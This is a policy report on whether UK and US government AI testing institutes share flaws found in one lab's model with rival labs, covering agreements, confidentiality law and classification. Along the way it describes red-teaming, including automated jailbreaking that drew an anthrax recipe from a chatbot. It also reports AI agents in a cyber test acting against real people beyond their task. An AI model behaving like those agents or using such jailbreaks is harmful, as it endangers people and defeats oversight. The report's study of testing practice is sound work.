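# Do government AI testing institutes pass findings from one lab's model to other labs?

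## What do the two institutes do, and what kinds of findings do they make?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are small government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before their public release. Each tests models from several competing companies, so its staff can learn of a flaw in one company's model that a rival's model may share, since the leading developers build broadly similar systems and protect them in similar ways. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the institutes are allowed to tell the rival, or whether they ever have. The agreements under which companies provide their models appear to be unpublished, and outsiders know about them mostly from government announcements, officials' statements and press reports.

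### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It took over from an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its roughly 100 employees come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. By then they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

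The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

AISI also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Later that month Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back a further batch of models until US authorities had tested them. Neither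 company had confirmed this when ITPro published.

The break was only partial. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But a company can shut the institute out at will, which gives the institute an obvious reason to keep that company's secrets.

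AISI also tests open-weight models, which it can do without permission because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. These developers have given the institute nothing in confidence, so the difficulty of telling rivals about findings arises mostly with models that companies have shared privately.

### The US centre

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026, news agencies were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (this report continues to use CAISI). The new name fits a 29 September order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace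 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

Five developers have agreed to give the centre access. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first, in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre was to receive major new models from the two companies before and after public release, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

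Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were unreleased at the time. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week without giving a reason. It did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report ARY News published as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

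CAISI has no more legal force than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. By then its parent, the Commerce Department, had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision. CAISI also receives only about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at one-eighth of AISI's budget and Transformer at a little over one-sixth. Transformer also noted that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with recent models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. That is weak evidence about what CAISI finds, because the companies decide what goes into those documents.

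From June 2026, the White House took closer control of CAISI. That month, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, though its internal testing continued. The Wall Street Journal reported this, relying on unnamed people familiar with the matter (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A month later, the Associated Press found that CAISI was still publishing nothing and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked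 to report informally to a White House office (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

A separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, dates from 4 October 2026. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it and told it to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the role the government should play. It will also review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and of jailbreaks, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That review covers reports made to government agencies. No record found gives the Force authority over CAISI or a role in warning developers.

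The administration may not release more documents soon. In November it declined to give key papers on its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### One test from start to finish

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 is a good example of the process because both the institute and the developer have spoken about it.

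OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased version of the model, and AISI ran it with the safeguards disabled. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a separate filter on requests and answers. Testers can measure what the model is able to do when the safeguards are off, and how well the safeguards work when they are on. Developers also "frequently" give CAISI models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement.

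The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection and no login for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, and AISI had planted no weak point for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but took longer, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

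AISI gave reasons why its result might overstate or understate the models' abilities. No human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. But larger budgets or a human helper might have produced stronger results. AISI called its estimate "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

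AISI showed its results to the prime minister, then published them on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI told reporters that the released version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests than the one AISI had tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish report. The company did not credit the test for the change in that statement.

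The link between a finding and a fix is easier to see when AISI tests a model's safeguards by attacking them. Xander Davies, who leads that work, told the New York Times that his team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips from it. He said the team shares such findings with the company, and "They try to fix it, report something back to us." This is Davies's own account of the usual practice, and it covers only the company whose model was tested.

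### Four kinds of finding

A finding here means anything an institute learns from a test. AISI's founding paper divided the planned tests by subject: misuse, effects on society, the security of the system and loss of human control. Sorting the results by what another developer could do about them is more useful for deciding who else should be told.

A weakness in one model's safeguards is the clearest example of a finding that other developers would want to know about, because the same attack might work on their models. Testers usually demonstrate such a weakness with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The New York Times watched AISI staff ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, and the staff then used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts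 until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. Another developer that knew about the attack could try it on its own model and fix any weakness before an outsider found it.

Software vulnerabilities are flaws in ordinary code. They may be in the product a company has built around its model, or in a third-party program that a model learns to attack during a test. They matter to another developer if it runs the same code. Writers do not always distinguish these flaws from jailbreaks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release, a phrase that could refer to either.

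The Zero Energy result is a different kind of finding, a dangerous capability. The model did what the testers asked, and the concern is that it was able to. There may be nothing to fix, but another developer would want to know so that it could prepare tests and safeguards in time, because its own next model may soon be able to do the same. For example, AISI estimates on its website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

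The last kind of finding is unwanted behaviour, where a model does something nobody asked for. In August 2026 AISI disclosed a serious case in which AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs live, and that by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. Any developer that runs similar agents in similar tests would want to hear of such a case early, so that it could tighten its own controls first.

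### Three routes for a finding

An institute can share a finding with developers in three ways. It can tell only the company whose model it tested, which is the practice Davies described. It can publish the finding, in which case every developer learns of it at the same time as everyone else, including would-be attackers. Or it can send a private warning, a confidential message to a developer about something the institute found in another company's model.

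Some findings are safer to publish than others. AISI could announce that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated network without teaching anyone how to do it. But anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the developers block it. The New York Times would not even name the chatbot that provided the anthrax recipe. So institutes often have the most reason to withhold, at least temporarily, the findings that rival labs could most readily act on, which are jailbreaks and software flaws.

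Findings would therefore pass from one lab to another mainly through private warnings, which leave little public trace. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with "certain government agencies and companies". It is unclear whether those companies ever include a competitor of the company whose model was tested. This matters more in the American case because, as long as CAISI publishes nothing, a private warning is the only way another developer could hear of a new finding from the centre itself.

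## What do the published agreements say about telling other labs?

The main public documents about AISI and CAISI neither require nor forbid the institutes to warn other developers about a flaw in a competitor's model. These documents are policy papers, press announcements and statements of intent, and the testing agreements themselves appear to be unpublished. But the public documents show who each government had in mind to receive findings, and some leave more room for private warnings than others.

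### The UK founding paper

The UK made the broadest promise to share findings. In its November 2023 plans for the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed three functions: testing models, researching safety and improving the exchange of information. For the third, DSIT planned voluntary channels between the institute and other governments, private companies, academics, civil society and the public. It also wrote that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with a similar list of recipients, including private companies.

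This wording is broad enough to cover a private warning. The company whose model AISI tested and its competitors are all private companies, and DSIT did not distinguish between them. But DSIT did not say how to decide when sharing is appropriate, so AISI could tell other developers a great deal or nothing and still keep the promise.

DSIT also wrote that competition law and sensitivities around intellectual property can limit what companies tell each other, and that the institute "could act as a trusted intermediary". Competition law is a concern because rivals who share commercially sensitive information may coordinate instead of competing. If AISI found a jailbreak that worked on one company's model, that company might not want to describe the weakness to a rival, and lawyers on both sides might object to the two discussing unreleased products. AISI could give the rival enough detail to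 check its own model without the companies speaking to each other.

DSIT may not have had this in mind. It wrote that the institute "will" share findings, but only that it "could" be an intermediary. In the same paragraph, it complained that developers had no clear channels for giving the government information, so it may have wanted an intermediary for what companies volunteer, not for what AISI finds in its own tests. An intermediary also eases worries about competition law more than worries about intellectual property, because the details of how a company protects its model are still that company's secrets when a government body passes them on.

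The department pointed out that fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety already have similar processes. It also suggested a way for academics and the public to report vulnerabilities in AI systems already in use, so that the government and "other relevant actors" would hear about them. That resembles coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies, gives them time to fix it and then publishes it. DSIT did not commit AISI to handling its own findings this way.

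The founding paper states policy and has no legal force. The government's website now labels it as a publication of the Sunak government, which left office in 2024. The paper is good evidence of what ministers wanted when they set up the institute, but much weaker evidence of what developers later agreed to.

### AISI's publication policy

Three months later, AISI said in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential, because someone who knew them could manipulate the results.

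These restrictions apply to publication. The passage sets no such limit on confidential messages to companies, so it leaves open whether AISI may send them a private warning. The reasons for withholding information from the public also apply differently to competitors. A competitor could use a jailbreak to fix its own model, but a company may object more to a competitor seeing proprietary information, such as the design of its safeguards, than to anyone else seeing it.

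AISI's secrecy about its methods could make it harder to warn other developers, even if the tested developer had no objection. To reproduce an attack, another developer would want the prompts and perhaps the software that generated them. It could then train its next model to resist those particular prompts without making it much safer in general, and AISI's next test would overstate the model's safety.

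The same document includes an early example of what AISI was willing to publish. AISI and the company Faculty AI had examined how easily people could get around the safeguards of large language models. AISI reported that basic prompting broke one model's safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours and relatively little skill. It did not name the model or print the prompts, so a developer reading the document could learn that such attacks worked but would have had to rediscover them.

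AISI also mentioned feedback, which it gives with no guarantee of accuracy. The same sentence refers to "the parties whose systems we evaluate", so the feedback probably goes to the developers whose models were tested.

### The UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 DSIT signed memoranda with three of the companies whose models AISI tests. The memoranda deal mostly with economic growth, science and public services, and each has a short passage on security. None mentions passing findings to other developers or AISI acting as an intermediary.

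The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. The two sides agreed to continue their research with AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks. The only specific information they planned to share was Anthropic's own data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models.

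DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) says that OpenAI's partnership with AISI may grow to include "a new technical information sharing programme", but it does not show that the programme ever began. The two sides did not specify what the programme would cover or who would share information with whom. They also proposed to deepen knowledge "across government" of models' capabilities and risks, which suggests that much of the information would go from OpenAI to officials.

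DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most detailed of the three and runs for 36 months. Google DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. It also promised to exchange more technical information about what such models can do and how they affect the world, including signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. AISI and the company signed a separate research memorandum at the same time. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it as a two-way arrangement with shared access to data and ideas and joint publications. The first topics were AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The announcement does not include the text of the research memorandum.

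AISI could use a two-way exchange like this to give a private warning, such as telling Google DeepMind about a weakness it had found in one of OpenAI's models. But if AISI had promised OpenAI to keep the weakness secret, a memorandum with Google DeepMind could not release it from that promise. Whether AISI can give a private warning therefore depends mainly on its agreement with the company whose model has the flaw.

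All three memoranda are voluntary and "not legally binding". They are also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, so they do not change any contract the two sides have made or, in Google DeepMind's case, may make later. That phrase is standard and does not prove that such contracts exist, but companies probably ask for some binding protection before they hand over unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. The Google DeepMind memorandum has rules for personal data but none for trade secrets, which would make sense if another agreement covered them.

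The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not promise AISI access to models, so its tests of their models must rest on some other arrangement. AISI's access proved fragile in autumn 2026. On 12 October, weeks after the White House reportedly asked for models to be held back, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before their release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

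### The US agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024, the US agency NIST announced that it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements "to their models", which most naturally means that each company would hear about its own models. The wording could also cover advice to OpenAI based on a test of Anthropic's model, but nothing in the announcement suggests that NIST was planning this. The UK institute was to help with the feedback. In the White House's later *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments promised to advance the partnership between their institutes.

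The language was looser by May 2026, when NIST wrote that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support information-sharing" but did not name the recipients. NIST said the agreements were meant to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily and to give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. The first purpose requires at least some findings to reach a company that can act on them, but NIST did not specify whether that could be a company other than the one tested.

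It was more specific about sharing within the government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If officials classified a finding, CAISI could share it only with people who have security clearance, which might prevent CAISI from warning another lab even if the tested developer had consented.

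The status of the May announcement is uncertain. White House officials told CAISI to take it off the website while they completed an executive order on AI, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Its removal does not cancel the underlying agreements, and there is no sign that the companies withdrew. But according to the same report, CAISI, as a civilian agency, had previously been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, and analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

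### The AI Action Plan

NIST also wrote in May that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan calls for the government to tell the private sector about AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies. CAISI is part of a federal agency, and a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is arguably an AI vulnerability. If so, the plan gives CAISI a reason to warn other developers.

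It is unclear how far this goes in practice. "The private sector" could mean other AI developers, but it could equally mean the banks, hospitals and utilities that use AI products and need to protect themselves. The plan is a set of recommendations, so it could not override a confidentiality promise CAISI had made to a developer. NIST also did not say which parts of the plan it had written into the new agreements.

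The government has acted on a related part of the plan, its recommendation on how to respond when something goes wrong with an AI system. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents. The practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's controls. NIST presented them as progress on the recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

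According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should report such incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA, and tell the public where appropriate. If developers follow this advice, CAISI will learn about unwanted behaviour at several companies and be well placed to notice a pattern. Press accounts of the practices don't mention CAISI then alerting other developers. A developer could still inform its competitors by publishing the details.

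### The voluntary cyber tests of August 2026

The executive order behind the newest tests comes closest of any American text to permitting cross-lab sharing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

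That phrase does not limit the recipients to the model's developer. Read literally, it would let the agencies tell Google what they had measured in a model from OpenAI. But it covers assessments of cyber capabilities, from which a competitor could probably learn how dangerous a model is but not how to get past its safeguards. The process is also classified, which narrows the audience. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the process, rather than CAISI, and gives Commerce, acting through NIST, a consulting role.

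Another clause of the order could restrict sharing. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The restrictions on use may matter as much as those on disclosure, because they might stop officials from using what they learn in a test to help a competitor, even if they never name the model tested. The order does not explain how agencies should balance these protections against the instruction to share. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to demand a warning.

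The order has a separate process for flaws in ordinary software. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of patches. If a model under test discovered a flaw in a widely used program, this could be a way to get the fix to every lab that runs it. This part of the order mentions only software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks.

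The detailed rules for the cyber tests might specify who sees the results, but the White House has kept them secret. On 3 August an official announced that the tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News, 2026).

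Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details. The columnist thought this was less sinister than it looked. He saw the real value of the tests as giving the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the results are mainly for the government, and warning other labs is at most a secondary aim.

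The secrecy also affects developers unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. So if the framework has a rule about sharing results between developers, the largest labs may already know about it, while smaller ones may not know there is anything to ask for.

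### Freedom-of-information requests and the unpublished terms

The Protect Democracy Project requested the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act. After that request and the lawsuit that followed, the government released 132 pages in September 2026. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework even then as only "very partly" revealed, and the November refusal left key papers secret. The framework is separate from the testing agreements that developers have signed with CAISI or AISI.

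The public documents don't mention sharing findings with other labs, but without those agreements we can't conclude that it is prohibited. Press announcements leave out most of what is in a contract. If a clause allowed an institute to share anonymised findings with other developers, the government would have little reason to mention it in a short public statement, and the company might prefer that it didn't.

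Permission also can't be inferred from an announcement that doesn't mention telling other labs. Confidentiality clauses are routine when a company lets outsiders examine an unreleased product, and announcements rarely mention them. DSIT's promise to share findings "appropriately" and the White House's to do so "as appropriate" left room for any confidentiality terms a developer had negotiated.

The public documents are all consistent with unpublished agreements that forbid an institute from telling anyone outside government what it found. They are also consistent with agreements that let the institute warn competitors if the tested developer agrees, or if the institute removes everything that identifies the model. The agreements might also not address whether an institute can tell other labs, in which case the answer would depend on the general law of confidentiality and on what the developer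 and the institute understood when the developer shared the model.

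## What would confidentiality law let an institute tell a competitor?

Under the general law of confidentiality in both countries, an institute could probably give a competitor an attack method that the institute's own staff had invented. It would need the tested developer's consent to share that developer's confidential safeguard design. The law is less clear about cases between these two, such as telling the competitor that the attack worked. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so the best guides are statutes, older cases and the contracts that NIST has published for other kinds of research.

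### What NIST's public contracts protect

In December 2023 NIST wrote a template contract for members of its AI safety consortium, a group of outside organisations that do joint research with the agency. The contract is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard agreement between a federal laboratory and a research partner. It indicates what protection NIST's lawyers consider normal for an AI company's secrets, though it does not govern pre-deployment testing. Under clause 4.6, national-security tests of specific models need a separate agreement.

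Clause 4.1 stops NIST from disclosing a member's proprietary information outside the government without the member's written consent. Clause 4.2 rules out sharing it with the consortium's non-federal members, so membership alone doesn't give one company access to another's proprietary information.

Much then depends on what counts as proprietary. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a general template for research with a single partner, defines it roughly as confidential information that the company provides and has developed entirely at private expense. The company must also label it as proprietary when handing it over. A weakness that government testers discover fits this definition badly, because the company did not provide it and could not have labeled a flaw it didn't know about.

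The consortium template and NIST's general template share six exceptions. Information is not proprietary if NIST already had it, if it becomes public through no fault of NIST's, or if NIST receives it from someone with no duty to keep it secret. It is also not proprietary if the company gives it to an outsider with no such duty, if NIST discloses it with the company's written approval, or if NIST develops it independently "without reference to information disclosed hereunder".

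Clauses 4.4 and 4.5 of the consortium template cover research results and set a 30-day review. In the general template, each side has 30 days to check anything the other plans to disclose publicly for proprietary information or unpatented inventions. CAISI could argue that a confidential message to one company is not a public disclosure and needs no review. The tested developer could reply that it most wants a review when the recipient is a direct rival.

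The consortium template may be out of date. NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and has since sent the original members amendments to their agreements, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

A NIST presentation from March 2026 also gives some direct evidence about the testing agreements. NIST (2026) listed its arrangements with frontier labs as memoranda of understanding, separately from its CRADAs. It wrote that the memoranda provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and testing methods, and that they waive the companies' terms of service so that CAISI can jailbreak the models. NIST did not name the recipients of the results. The natural reading is that CAISI reports in confidence to the company it tested, but helping a second company improve its safeguards would serve the same purpose. The presentation predates the announcement of the May 2026 agreements,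 whose terms may differ.

NIST has published one contract that lets it share a company's test results with its competitors. The contract covers ARIA, a research programme in which companies submit chatbots for NIST to evaluate, including by attacking their safeguards. Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, a company's access credentials and connecting software are proprietary, but the chatbot's answers are not. NIST may publish the anonymised answers and its results, or share them with the other companies taking part. The stakes are much lower than in CAISI's tests, since the chatbots plan meals, give directions and avoid spoiling television plots. The agreement also excludes testing for oversight or certification. NIST could still offer the frontier labs a similar clause.

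### American law

Even if a testing agreement isn't legally binding, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information in a way "not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses their job.

The act covers information that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, if an official learned it at work or "by reason of any examination or investigation". Testing a model is arguably an examination, so the act might cover a weakness that CAISI discovered as well as documents that the company supplied. But prosecutors must prove that the official disclosed confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual.

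CAISI could avoid the problem if some law authorised its warnings. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court decided that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on a power that Congress granted. The government had relied on regulations made under an executive order about discrimination by federal contractors, and the court found the link to any statute on disclosure too weak. This is an obstacle for CAISI because Congress has not passed a law establishing it. Draft bills to give it permanent legal standing had not passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST explained that month that CAISI's role as industry's main contact for AI testing comes from the commerce secretary. The June 2026 executive order directs agencies to share cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate",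 but after *Chrysler* it is doubtful that an executive order alone could authorise the disclosure of trade secrets.

Congress has given NIST general powers to do research on AI, and NIST might argue that these cover warnings. No court appears to have tested that argument for AI findings. Getting the tested developer's written consent would be much safer, because a developer that had agreed to share a secret could hardly complain that CAISI disclosed it.

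A second statute, *15 USC 3710a*, governs cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). It forbids the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a federal laboratory obtains from its CRADA partner. If the laboratory's own results would have been confidential had they come from the partner, the laboratory's director "may" protect them for up to five years. A newer version of the statute allows up to 30 years in special cases, such as certain nuclear information, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*. Because the director can choose whether to protect findings that government scientists make themselves, the statute helps anyone who wants CAISI to share them.

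This statute may not apply to CAISI's tests, because NIST calls its arrangements with the labs memoranda, not CRADAs. But the statute defines a CRADA by what the two sides do, and the definition covers almost any agreement in which a federal laboratory and a company both contribute staff, equipment or other resources to specified research. A court could therefore decide that a memorandum on joint testing is a CRADA.

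The research statute borrows its definition of confidential commercial information from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. FOIA's fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a phrase that does not naturally describe a result the government produced. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Unreleased models would usually meet that test. A competitor could file a FOIA request for a finding, but this would be a poor substitute for a private warning because the agency could refuse and anything it released would be public.

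A company that learned of a planned warning could try to stop it. It can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but under *Chrysler* it can ask a court to review the agency's decision to disclose. Under the general CRADA template, a dispute goes to the people who signed the agreement, and either side can end the agreement if they fail to settle it. CAISI might worry more about losing access to the company's next model than about a lawsuit.

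### British law

The main rule in the UK is breach of confidence, which judges developed. Under the standard test, from the 1960s case *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers)*, the information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret, and the recipient must have used it without permission, normally to the owner's detriment. The duty doesn't require a contract, so AISI would owe it to a company that lent AISI an unreleased model, even though AISI's published memoranda are not legally binding.

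The test fits information that the company hands over better than it fits a weakness that AISI discovers. But a later case makes it risky for AISI to assume it can freely share what it discovers. In *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016), a senior tax official had told two journalists, off the record, about a businessman's tax schemes. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. It said that a public body that obtains confidential information in the course of its duties generally owes a duty to the person who supplied it, or whom it concerns, not to use it for other purposes. A weakness that AISI finds in a company's model is still information that concerns that company.

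Whether AISI could warn a competitor would therefore probably depend on wording the public can't read, namely how its agreement with the company describes the purpose of sharing the model. A warning arguably serves that purpose if it is to make AI safer in general, but is harder to justify if the stated purpose is to help that company improve its own model.

Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, the British rule has a public-interest exception. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish confidential documents that cast doubt on a breathalyser's accuracy, because the risk of wrongful convictions outweighed the manufacturer's interest in secrecy. In *W v Egdell* (1989), the same court accepted that a psychiatrist could send his confidential report on a dangerous patient to the hospital and the government, because they were responsible for decisions about the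 patient's release. Judges are more willing to excuse a disclosure that goes only to people who can prevent the harm.

A private warning about a serious danger would fit that principle well. If AISI found a jailbreak that extracted usable instructions for a biological weapon, and had good reason to think that a rival developer's public model had the same flaw, it would have a strong case for telling the rival enough to block the attack. Its case would be weaker if the jailbreak only produced rude jokes, or if AISI could have got the tested developer's consent within a day. The exception protects AISI only after someone has challenged its decision, so officials could not be sure in advance that it would apply.

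The American template has a narrower provision for emergencies. It preserves employees' legal rights to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, and it protects communications to Congress. These provisions help employees alert the government but don't authorise them to tell another lab.

Britain also has a Freedom of Information Act, passed in 2000, which covers AISI because the institute is part of a government department. Section 41 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the source could sue over. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests, unless the public interest favours release. AISI's own test results are more likely to fall under section 43, since AISI produced them. Section 24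 provides an exemption for national security. These exemptions let AISI refuse public requests, but they don't prohibit it from volunteering information to a company. Whether it can do that depends on the law of confidence.

### Classified findings

The government can also block a warning by classifying the finding. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets US officials classify information that the government produces or controls if disclosing it could damage national security. Eligible subjects include weapons of mass destruction and scientific or technological matters related to national security. These categories could cover many results from tests of a model's cyber or biological abilities.

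A competitor's cleared employees would also have to show a need to know. The company might still be unable to fix its model, because they could not describe the problem to uncleared engineers, who may be the people who maintain the safeguards, or put the details into the company's ordinary computer systems.

CAISI could ask the agency that classified the finding to approve an unclassified version, perhaps containing only the fix. The agency might refuse if it hoped to use the weakness against foreign systems, since it would not want many companies to learn of it. One goal of CAISI's testing taskforce, which includes the National Security Agency and the defence and energy departments, is to give findings to national-security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to NIST.

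British officials face similar limits. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, it can be a crime for them to make a damaging disclosure about security, intelligence or defence without lawful authority.

### Competition law

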